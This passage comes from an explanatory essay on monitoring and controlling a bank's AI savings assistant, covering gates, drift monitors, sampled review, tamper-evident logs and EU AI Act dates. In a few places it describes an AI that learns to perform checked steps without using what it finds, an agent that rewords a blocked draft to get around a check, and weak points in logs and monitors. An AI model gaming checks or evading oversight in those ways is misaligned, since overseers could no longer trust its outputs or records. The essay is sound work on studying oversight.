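| Benchmark rates hold | 15% | 24.6% | 2.7% | 6.0% | 15% |
| False alarms have increased | 15% | 24.6% | 5.1% | 8.0% | 24% |
| Omissions have doubled but none is critical | 30% | 8.5% | 2.7% | 4.4% | 8% |
| Rates are those found on vendors' notes | 15% | 51.7% | 22.4% | 26.8% | 110% |

The last result is impossible, so the clinic would at least know that something was wrong. The third row is more dangerous, because omissions have doubled while the estimate has almost halved. This can happen even if nobody changes the detector. In the benchmark, the pipeline flagged 60 of the 151 notes that lacked a critical fact but only 12 of the other 142. The 24.6% detection rate therefore depends on the benchmark's mix of omissions, and it will change if a scribe begins to drop different kinds of fact.

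A fixed set of test notes, like the one for the bank's fee checker, would show whether the detector has changed. To find out whether the omissions have changed, clinicians have to read current notes, including some that the pipeline didn't flag. Suppose they read all 60 flagged notes and confirm omissions in 37, then read 100 of the remaining 940 at random and find omissions in 12. They can then estimate that 37 + 940 × 0.12, or about 150, notes have omissions, without relying on the benchmark's rates.

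Reading 160 randomly chosen notes would give about as precise an estimate, so the pipeline hardly reduces the reading needed to make one. It is more useful for checking every note between reviews and for directing clinicians to omissions they can correct.

### Checking the procedure instead of the content

None of this helps the widowed customer, because no list of facts from her conversation includes the suggestion to wait. The bank can instead set out steps that make good advice more likely. It might require the assistant to ask when a customer will need the money, look up the customer's other accounts, and send any deposit over £100,000 to a human adviser. A program can check the record of these steps before releasing the advice.

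The program can check only what somebody recorded. *Intrusion Detection for Agentic Processes* (2026), a conceptual design for monitoring the steps of AI agents, treats a step with no record as "unobserved" rather than inferring that it never happened. It calculates what share of the steps due so far have matching records. If the assistant should have taken four steps and the log contains three, the result is 75%, whether the assistant skipped a step or the log failed. When no step is due, the design gives no score, which avoids the fault Bhardwaj and colleagues found in checks that pass because there is nothing to check. The paper describes the result as "a narrow matching signal, not a completeness or correctness proof".

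A complete record still doesn't guarantee complete advice. The assistant can ask the widow when she needs the money, look up her accounts and send the case to an adviser, who approves it without considering the estate. The assistant may also retrieve a record and ignore it. If its developers train it to pass the procedural check, it might learn to take the steps without using what it finds.

The best argument for procedural checks is that they can make omissions less likely, even though they can't rule them out. An adviser who never sees a case can't notice what is missing. The bank can find out whether a particular step helps only by examining the advice that follows.

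### What admission decides in Flow-by-Flow

Sending more cases to experts works only while the experts have time to read them. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, addresses this problem in patent offices, courts and academic journals, where anyone can submit documents and AI has made them easy to write. If an AI system screened the submissions for quality, someone would have to check for its mistakes, and if people did the screening, they would use up the time the design is meant to protect. Naito therefore proposes to admit submissions for review without judging their content.

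The admission step counts features such as a patent application's claims, pages and references. It divides each count *f*<sub>*i*</sub> by the median *m*<sub>*i*</sub> for past applications, giving *x*<sub>*i*</sub>, and combines the results into a score:

*S* = ∏<sub>*i*</sub> max(1, *x*<sub>*i*</sub>)<sup>*w*<sub>*i*</sub></sup>

Here *w*<sub>*i*</sub> is the weight of feature *i*. With weights of 1, an application with twice the median number of claims, pages and references scores 8. An application at or below the median on all three scores 1, so citing very little can't offset a very large number of claims.

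An application enters the review queue directly if its score is below a threshold, the office has verified the applicant's identity, and the applicant hasn't exceeded a limit on submissions. Otherwise the applicant must first spend time on it in person, for example by waiting at an office. If the basic wait is two hours and the threshold is 4, an application that scores 8 requires a four-hour wait. Naito uses waiting only to show that such a system is possible and doesn't recommend it, because it would burden disabled people and people who live far away.

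A separate rule limits the reviewers' total time, perhaps to 100 hours a week, and unfinished work moves to the next week. Reviewers then don't have to rush, but the queue can still grow. The office compares reviewers' workloads with their error rates and sets the limit below the point where errors begin to rise.

A program can easily decide all of these steps because they depend on counts, identities and hours, but human reviewers must judge whether a document is correct or complete. The scoring may make an incomplete document easier to admit, because deleting a section can lower the score but never raise it. Naito also acknowledges that a summary containing only statements from its source can reverse the source's meaning by leaving something out.

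The paper has no data from a working system. Its simulation compares the full design with simply adding reviewers, and under the assumed conditions the design delays overload by a median of three years. If the scoring initially removes only half the load and stops working within five years, the design lasts longer than extra reviewers in 19.9% of simulated cases. Naito expects applicants to use AI to adapt their documents to the scoring. Once they have, only a judgement of content will detect the remaining differences between documents.

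If the work grows by 30% a year, doubling the number of reviewers postpones overload by only 2.6 years. The bank has more control over its workload than a patent office because it decides how much its assistant does. But its advisers' time is also limited, so they will have to read a sample of the assistant's output.

### Expert samples and later outcomes

Suppose the assistant has 1,000 conversations in a month and an adviser needs 15 minutes to review one. Reading them all would take 250 hours, and reading 100 at random would take 25. If the advisers find important omissions in ten of the 100, the rate for the whole month is probably between 6% and 17%. The sample must include conversations that passed every procedural check. If eight of the ten omissions occurred in those conversations, the bank will know that its procedure isn't enough.

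The advisers will miss some omissions too. Fox and colleagues cite a study in which physicians caught only a quarter to a third of the omissions planted in AI-drafted messages to patients, though they did no better with other errors. Naito recommends measuring reviewers' accuracy by inserting known errors among the cases they read. If the bank's advisers find half of the planted omissions, the ten real ones they found suggest a true total of about 20.

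That correction is valid only if planted omissions are as easy to find as real ones, and the scribe study shows how different the two can be. Somebody also has to think of each planted omission, so the test can't measure how well advisers notice omissions that nobody at the bank has thought of.

Experts may not agree on what was required, either. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, ten clinicians agreed only fairly well on whether an automated judge's flags were genuine. Two models that graded the importance of clinical details agreed barely more than they would have by chance until the researchers gave them a written scale. The bank should therefore have two advisers read some of the same conversations, write down what they consider important, and report how often they disagree.

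Later outcomes can reveal omissions that no reviewer recognised at the time. If the widow locks her money away in March and has to pay a penalty to withdraw it in September because the estate is delayed, her complaint may show the bank what the assistant left out. A bad outcome doesn't prove there was an omission, though. If an unforeseeable dispute delayed the estate, even a good adviser might not have warned her, so reviewers should consider what the assistant could have known in March.

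The bank also has to match each outcome to the right decision. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026) proposes a standard for judging the quality of content moderation from records of reversed decisions and confirmed misses. The standard counts each reversal in the same group as the original decision, so a complaint upheld in September about advice given in March would count as an error for March. It also requires organisations to report how many decisions people could complain about, to set targets independently of the results, and to say whether each accuracy figure comes from a sample, comes from complaints or is asserted without evidence.

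An organisation using the standard can reach one of three conclusions: a finding, no finding or "uninformative". For omissions at the bank, "uninformative" will often be the right conclusion, because the widow and the customers who would once have heard about B may never learn that they have anything to complain about.

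## Joining the two kinds of oversight in one system

A conformance check lets the bank assess advice before the customer sees it, but it can't reveal a trend. Complaints and samples can, but only after customers have acted on the advice. The bank can use both methods, as long as the results of each reach a person or program that can act on them.

### The parts and what passes between them

Suppose the assistant proposes to recommend account A. The proposal goes to a *gate*, the program that runs the conformance checks and can hold back an output. The gate looks up the relevant facts, applies the rules and writes a record to a log, then releases the recommendation, blocks it or sends it to an adviser. A drift monitor later counts the proposals in the log, and advisers read a random sample of conversations. If the monitor or the advisers find a problem, a named person decides what to do. At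 the bank this is the head of savings, who can tighten a rule, restore an earlier version of the assistant or authorise a new baseline.

| From | To | What passes |
|---|---|---|
| Gate | Log | The proposed output, the facts and rule versions used, the verdict and the output released |
| Log | Drift monitor | The account proposed and the kind of customer, in order |
| Log | Advisers | Random conversations, including those that passed |
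| Drift monitor and advisers | Head of savings | Alarms and confirmed faults, with the records behind them |
| Head of savings | Gate and assistant | New rules, or an order to restore an earlier version |
| Head of savings | Drift monitor | Authorised baselines |
| Head of savings | Log | What she decided, when and why |

A verdict has no effect unless something can act on it. An article published by ISACA, a professional association for IT auditors, distinguishes the point where a program decides whether to allow an action from the point where a program carries out that decision. The article argues that many companies can score risks and detect anomalies but have nothing in the live path that can stop an action. It offers no survey data for this, but the distinction is useful. The bank's gate could decide correctly every time and still fail if the assistant can open accounts through a second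 connection that bypasses it.

The article also covers what happens when the gate stops working. Letting everything through during an outage removes the bank's protection, while blocking everything closes the service. The bank could instead let the assistant describe accounts but not open them.

### Where each requirement belongs

To decide where to put a requirement, the bank can ask whether a program can check it from what is visible now, and whether the bank could reverse the harm if an output violated it.

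| | Harm is reversible | Harm is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| A program can decide now | Use the gate, or check later if waiting is costly | Use the gate |
| A program cannot decide now | Release, then sample and monitor | Hold for a person, or block a wider class of actions that a program can recognise |

The gate can check each output against anything it has stored, so a daily spending limit belongs there. The even split between A and B belongs with the drift monitor, provided that customers can later switch accounts without a penalty.

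The requirements in the bottom right of the table are the hardest. Suppose the bank lets its assistant make transfers. A program can't tell whether a fraudster has deceived a customer into asking for one, and the money may be gone within minutes. The bank could hold every transfer above £1,000 to a new recipient until an employee has called the customer. A program can recognise those transfers, but the rule will also delay many honest ones.

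Whether an error can be reversed depends on the case. A customer who wrongly receives A can move the money tomorrow, but one who wrongly locks it into B may have to pay a penalty, so drift towards B could do more lasting damage. Marín and Chaudhary argue that wrongly blocking an action is harmful but reversible, whereas wrongly allowing one can be irreversible. That is often true, but a customer whose house deposit is wrongly blocked and arrives a day late may lose the house. The bank should therefore consider the harm from both kinds of error.

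### What the log must record

The monitor and the advisers can use only what the gate wrote down. Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, consider rules that a program can apply to a log, such as "this tool requires the user's prior approval". The program has three possible answers: the action complied, it broke the rule, or the rule is undecidable from the record. Their main formal result concerns the third:

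*If a rule requires a field that none of the relevant entries contains, the rule is undecidable from the record.*

"Undecidable" here refers to missing information, not to the algorithmic limits in the guard theorem. The gate can easily decide whether a customer is an adult when it has the customer's age. But if it stores only the word "pass", an auditor with only the log can't repeat the check.

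The result holds only if "requires" means that no verdict is possible without the field. Suppose payments must be approved and can't exceed £500. A reviewer using a log with no approval field can't tell whether a £400 payment complied, but can tell that a £600 payment broke the rule.

Auditors also need to know what happened around an action. Nian and colleagues describe an agent that reads customer records and then sends an email. The log contains both steps but omits that a check blocked an earlier draft, the agent reworded it, and a person approved the second attempt. Without those entries, an auditor can't tell a routine email from a successful attempt to get around the check. The bank's gate should therefore record blocked proposals as well as released ones.

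Nian and colleagues suggest marking the start and end of each phase to help auditors tell a skipped step from an unrecorded one, though they consider the problem unsolved.

They also rank logs by how well they resist tampering. Anyone with access to the weakest kind can change an entry unnoticed. A better log accepts additions but not deletions. In a *hash-chained* log, each entry includes a fingerprint of the one before, so altering an entry breaks the chain. Someone who controls the whole log could recompute all the later fingerprints, so the strongest logs also carry digital signatures that an outsider can verify.

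### Writing the record before releasing the output

If the gate releases an output before writing the record, a crash between the two steps leaves no record of the action. In *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, Beshane (2026) measures the overhead of avoiding this with a prototype that checks requests against a policy and returns a signed receipt for each decision. In *buffered* mode, the prototype hands the record to the operating system, which may still hold it in memory, and the receipt includes a notice that the record might not survive a crash. In the two *synchronised* modes, the prototype waits until the computer reports that the record is in storage.

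| Mode | Median time per request | Requests per second |
|---|---|---|
| Policy check only | 0.001 ms | 1.7 million |
| Signed record, buffered | 0.14 ms | 27,193 |
| Signed record, data synchronised | 16.0 ms | 240 |
| Signed record, fully synchronised | 16.0 ms | 244 |

These figures are for four worker threads. Using eight doubled the wait to about 32 ms without increasing requests per second, because the prototype writes records one at a time to keep them in order.

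The bank has about 1,000 conversations a month, and the prototype could write that many synchronised records in about four seconds, so waiting for each one would add little delay. A company whose agents take thousands of actions a second can't do this with a single log like Beshane's, but it could wait for the records of payments to be written and buffer those of less serious actions. Nian and colleagues report that, in a different system, checking actions and keeping tamper-evident records added a median delay of 8.3 ms.

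A system can create proof for outsiders after it has stored the records. Beshane's prototype groups stored records into batches and combines their fingerprints in a *Merkle tree*, which produces a single fingerprint that changes if any record changes. It then signs that fingerprint together with a reference to the previous batch. Sealing 100,000 records took 97 ms, and an auditor can verify one record without reading the others.

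Whoever holds the prototype's signing key can omit records before sealing a batch or show different histories to different people unless an outsider compares them. A signature also doesn't prove the model or the policy check ran correctly. Beshane tested one simple policy on one computer. Beshane also says an earlier version of the work claimed performance that its released code didn't reproduce.

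A logged decision doesn't prove that the action happened. If the computer crashes after the gate logs an approved payment but before it sends the money, the log will contain a payment that never happened. The bank therefore has to compare the log with its payment system after each restart.

To protect privacy, Beshane's log stores fingerprints of prompts instead of the prompts. An auditor can use a fingerprint to confirm that a copy is genuine, but a drift monitor can't use it to count how many explanations mention the withdrawal fee. The bank has to keep the account and the kind of customer in readable form, along with the full text of any conversation an adviser might review.

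### Harm before the alarm

Even with a complete log, some customers will receive worse advice before the monitor raises an alarm. Multiplying the detection delay by the excess share of A gives the number of customers steered to A whom the approved assistant would have told about B. The table uses the delays calculated earlier for the bank's CUSUM and adds the extreme case of an assistant that always recommends A.

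| A's share after the change | Conversations before the alarm | Excess share | Customers steered to A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 1,840 | 5 points | 92 |
| 58% | 840 | 8 points | 67 |
| 70% | 260 | 20 points | 52 |
| 100% | 97 | 50 points | 48 |

The smaller drift steers more customers in total because it takes much longer to detect. A drift to 52% could be worse than any of these. It would steer only about 20 customers a month, but the monitor might never detect it, and after a year it would have steered about 240.

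The bank can reduce these numbers by accepting more false alarms. The lower threshold of about 4 gives a false alarm roughly every ten months. With that threshold, about 40 customers would be steered before the alarm after a drift to 55%, and about 23 after a drift to 70%.

If the harm is reversible, these delays may be acceptable. The bank can't identify the 92 customers, but it knows it recommended A to about 1,012 people during the 1,840 conversations. It can offer all of them a free switch to B.

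Monitoring alone can be much too slow when harm is irreversible. Suppose the assistant makes payments, and a fault sends 20% of them to the wrong person. If the monitor again needs 260 cases to detect the fault, the assistant will already have misdirected 52 payments. At £5,000 each, that is £260,000. A more sensitive monitor would reduce the losses, but no monitor of outcomes can prevent the first one, because it can detect a fault only after a loss. If even one such payment is unacceptable, the bank needs a gate that compares each recipient with the customer's instruction.

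The time people take to respond also matters. If the head of savings takes three days to act on an alarm about a drift to 70%, the bank will have about 100 more conversations and steer 20 more customers. A company with 10,000 conversations a day would get the same alarm in under 40 minutes, but during a three-day delay it would have 30,000 more conversations and steer 6,000 more customers. That company would gain far more from a faster response than from a better statistical test.

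### Turning a finding into a rule

Suppose the bank's alarm sounds and the log shows that A's share has reached 70%. An analyst separates the customers by need and finds that the assistant now recommends A to 90% of those who want instant access, up from 80% at approval, and to 50% of the rest, up from 20%. Among 500 customers in the second group, 250 now get a recommendation for A, up from 100.

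Advisers read 50 of those 250 conversations and find no good reason for A in 30 of them. In 24 of those 30, the customer had stated on the bank's form that they wouldn't need the money for at least a year, compared with four of the other 20. The advisers therefore propose a rule that sends a case to an adviser whenever the customer answered "not for a year" on the form and the assistant proposes A. A program can check this rule using two recorded fields, whereas "Recommend only suitable accounts" was too vague for a program to check.

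Before approving the rule, the bank can run it on the log. If the sample is typical, the rule would send 140 of the 250 cases to advisers, including 20 with a good reason for A. It would catch 120 bad recommendations and miss another 30. At 15 minutes a case, the advisers would need 35 hours for every 1,000 customers, so the head of savings has to decide whether the improvement is worth that much of their time.

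The rule also doesn't repair the assistant. If advisers change all 120 bad recommendations to B, A's share of released recommendations falls from 70% to 58%, but the assistant still proposes A 70% of the time. The monitor should therefore keep counting proposals, and the head of savings should restore the earlier version while engineers look for the cause. She shouldn't authorise 58% as a new baseline just because the rule produces it.

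Some findings can't become useful rules. If advisers notice that explanations have become less considerate, a program that searches for polite phrases won't solve the problem, so the bank will have to keep sampling conversations.

### People and programs at each layer

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) divides human oversight into layers that resemble the bank's design. In the *real-time* layer, a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report for one patient. In the *systemic* layer, a developer watches for drift across many scans and retrains the system. In the *compliance* layer, a hospital officer uses patient reports to require retraining. One person can work in more than one layer. The radiologist who corrects a report can also tell the developer that the same mistake keeps occurring.

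Under the framework, overseers in each layer must receive the relevant information, notice it and interpret it correctly. They also need the authority and skill to intervene, and an intervention that is feasible at the time. If the head of savings receives every alarm but has no earlier version to restore, the bank has made her responsible for a system she can't control.

Marín and Chaudhary's RiskGate, a design for governing AI agents, automates much of what Gaube and colleagues assign to people. Several components check each request. Any of them can block it, and none can reverse another's block. The Autopilot, a further component that monitors trends, can tighten the system's limits or shut the system down. Only a person can loosen a limit directly, although a separate learning program slowly adjusts the thresholds for drift.

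| | Gaube and colleagues | RiskGate |
|---|---|---|
| A single output | A person corrects or overrides it | A program can block it |
| Behaviour over time | People watch trends, then retrain or redesign | A program measures trends and tightens limits |
| Changing what is allowed | People decide, within legal and contractual duties | A person has to approve direct loosening |
| What the researchers tried | Filled in a planning template for four uses of AI | Worked through equations for two invented cases |

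Gaube and colleagues applied their template to hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis. In the hiring case, they used it to identify a risk that two overseers might each leave a problem to the other. This suggests that the template is useful for planning, but they didn't measure whether people who used it caught more errors.

Automatic tightening is attractive when people respond slowly, but Marín and Chaudhary haven't yet shown that RiskGate tightens at the right time. In one of their invented cases, a lending program gradually blocks more applicants from a minority group. The Autopilot intervenes after 300 applications, 108 before an ordinary significance test would have raised an alarm, because the gap between the groups has passed a lower limit that the researchers chose. The test's *p*-value was then 0.152, so chance alone would produce a gap at least that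 large about 15% of the time. Acting earlier on weaker evidence usually means more false alarms, and Marín and Chaudhary don't report how many.

The same case shows that "tighter" can be hard to define. The harm comes from blocking too many people, so a program that could only block more would make it worse. The Autopilot increases the penalty for wrongful blocks, which should reduce blocking. This seems to conflict with the principle that the Autopilot may only restrict.

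In the other case, an attacker attempts five transfers of $4,800 to one destination, each below a $5,000 limit. The drift statistic only reaches 0.00184 after four transfers, against a threshold of 0.085. A history rule blocks the fifth, after $19,200 has gone. As written, the rule covers three or more small transfers that together reach the limit, so the third already qualified. RiskGate also combines the rule with a risk score, which the paper doesn't give for the third transfer. The case still shows why a drift monitor can't replace a history rule.

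Marín and Chaudhary also compared RiskGate with 11 failures that other researchers had documented in AI agents. They rated its coverage as high for two, partial for eight and low for one. The ratings are their own judgements about the design, and they report no measured detection rates.

### What later review is like for the reviewers

The combined design depends on people who read conversations long after they took place. Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, followed eight tutors for three months on a university statistics course where an AI assistant helped 159 students with exercises. The tutors reviewed anonymised conversations and commented on the assistant's behaviour. Each tutor had to review at least five conversations a week. At that minimum, they would have reviewed 480 conversations in 12 weeks, or about a fifth of the 2,493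 interactions the researchers counted.

The tutors found the workload manageable but repetitive, and they didn't know whether their comments had any effect. For most of the study the comments had none, because the lecturer wanted to assess their quality before changing what students saw. In week nine, the researchers used the comments to revise the assistant's instructions, mainly to shorten its explanations and make its hints less revealing. The tutors then saw more purpose in the work but remained unsure whether later comments mattered. The bank could avoid some of this uncertainty by telling advisers which of their findings led to a new rule and why it rejected the others.

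The tutors also lacked a common standard. One tutor faulted a behaviour in one conversation and the opposite behaviour in another. Faas and colleagues argue that a better interface can show reviewers where they disagree, but somebody has to decide how the assistant should behave. At the bank, that is a job for the head of savings. If she leaves it to the advisers, a change in the rate of reported faults may only mean that different people reviewed the conversations that month.

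The researchers later added a filter that let tutors choose which conversations to read. Tutors liked the filter, which made the task less monotonous. But conversations that reviewers choose out of interest aren't a random sample, so the bank couldn't use them to estimate how often faults occur. It could assign most reviews at random and let advisers choose the rest.

The study is good evidence of how such work can feel over several months, though it covers only eight people on one course, who had about three weeks with the new features. It didn't measure how many of the assistant's mistakes the tutors found.

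### Legal duties and their dates

The European Union's AI Act requires several parts of this design for systems it classes as high-risk, such as programs that assess people's creditworthiness. An assistant that compares savings accounts probably falls outside this category.

An amending law, the AI Omnibus, has delayed many of the duties. It took effect on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives 2 December 2027 as the new start date of the main high-risk rules for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses. Leaseurope, a trade body for leasing companies, reports that the date for systems built into regulated products is 2 August 2028. The original dates were 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027, respectively.

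| Duty | Part of the design | Applies from |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic record-keeping (Article 12) | Log | 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for systems built into products |
| Human oversight (Article 14) | Advisers and head of savings, with the power to intervene | The same dates |
| Post-market monitoring (Article 72) | Drift monitor and sampled review | Possibly 2 August 2026 for providers of some product-related systems |

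The date for post-market monitoring is less clear. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology regulation, reports that monitoring and incident reporting became compulsory on 2 August 2026 for providers of high-risk systems linked to certain regulated products. The Omnibus postponed the rules that define which systems are high-risk, so it is uncertain how the duty works in the meantime. The European Commission must publish guidance on monitoring plans, according to a timeline by the Future of Privacy Forum (2026).

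The monitoring duty falls on providers, the companies that supply the systems. When a bank buys its assistant, the bank has the conversations but the supplier knows when the model changed, so the two would have to share information to monitor drift well. Beshane points out that keeping a log doesn't satisfy the duty of human oversight, because Article 14 also concerns whether people are competent to interpret the system and able to override it.

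For high-risk uses of language models, such as investment recommendations, Hong Kong's Securities and Futures Commission expects licensed firms to have a person review the model's output before it reaches the user. The reviewer is then part of the check on each output. A reviewer may notice an unsuitable recommendation that a program can't detect, but the firm would still need to monitor drift over time.

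### Evidence for each action, and review after approval

Companies often concentrate on approving a system before they deploy it. *Article 14 at runtime*, a post on a European Commission forum, argues that this isn't enough for agents. Its example is an agent with permission to read, export and delete data. Each action may look harmless in a test, but together they can be used to steal data. The post therefore calls for a decision, a reason and a tamper-evident record for every consequential action.

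In the comments, Remy Wehrung objects that the more basic question is why anyone gave the agent all three permissions. He also warns that constant supervision could remove much of the benefit of using agents. Henri Sirkkavaara, who defends the post and promotes an open-source tool for this kind of record, replies that nobody can check the reasons for granting permissions without evidence of how the agent used them. They eventually agree that a company needs both the reasons and the evidence.

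The post's example supports a history rule more directly than it supports a record of each action, since a gate that checked the three actions separately would pass and record them all. But a record of each action lets someone reconstruct the sequence later. The post also interprets Article 14 as requiring this level of detail, though it acknowledges that the Act prescribes no technical architecture.

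Even a record of every action can fail to show a change in how people use the system. Erpenbach, in *Board Oversight of AI*, gives the example of a tool introduced to support decisions that in practice makes them, because staff approve whatever it recommends. In another example, staff begin ranking documents with a program approved for summarising them. Erpenbach proposes a regular "functional continuity review" to check whether the system still has the role that the company approved. Changes of model or provider, and new connections to other software, could also prompt the company to reopen the approval.

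The argument rests on examples, with no data on how often roles change. But it identifies something a monitor of outputs can't detect. Suppose the bank's advisers used to change 15% of the assistant's recommendations before passing them on, and now change 1%. The assistant may have improved, or the advisers may have stopped checking. The assistant's recommendations could have the same distribution in both periods, so the head of savings would have to look at what the advisers are doing to tell which.
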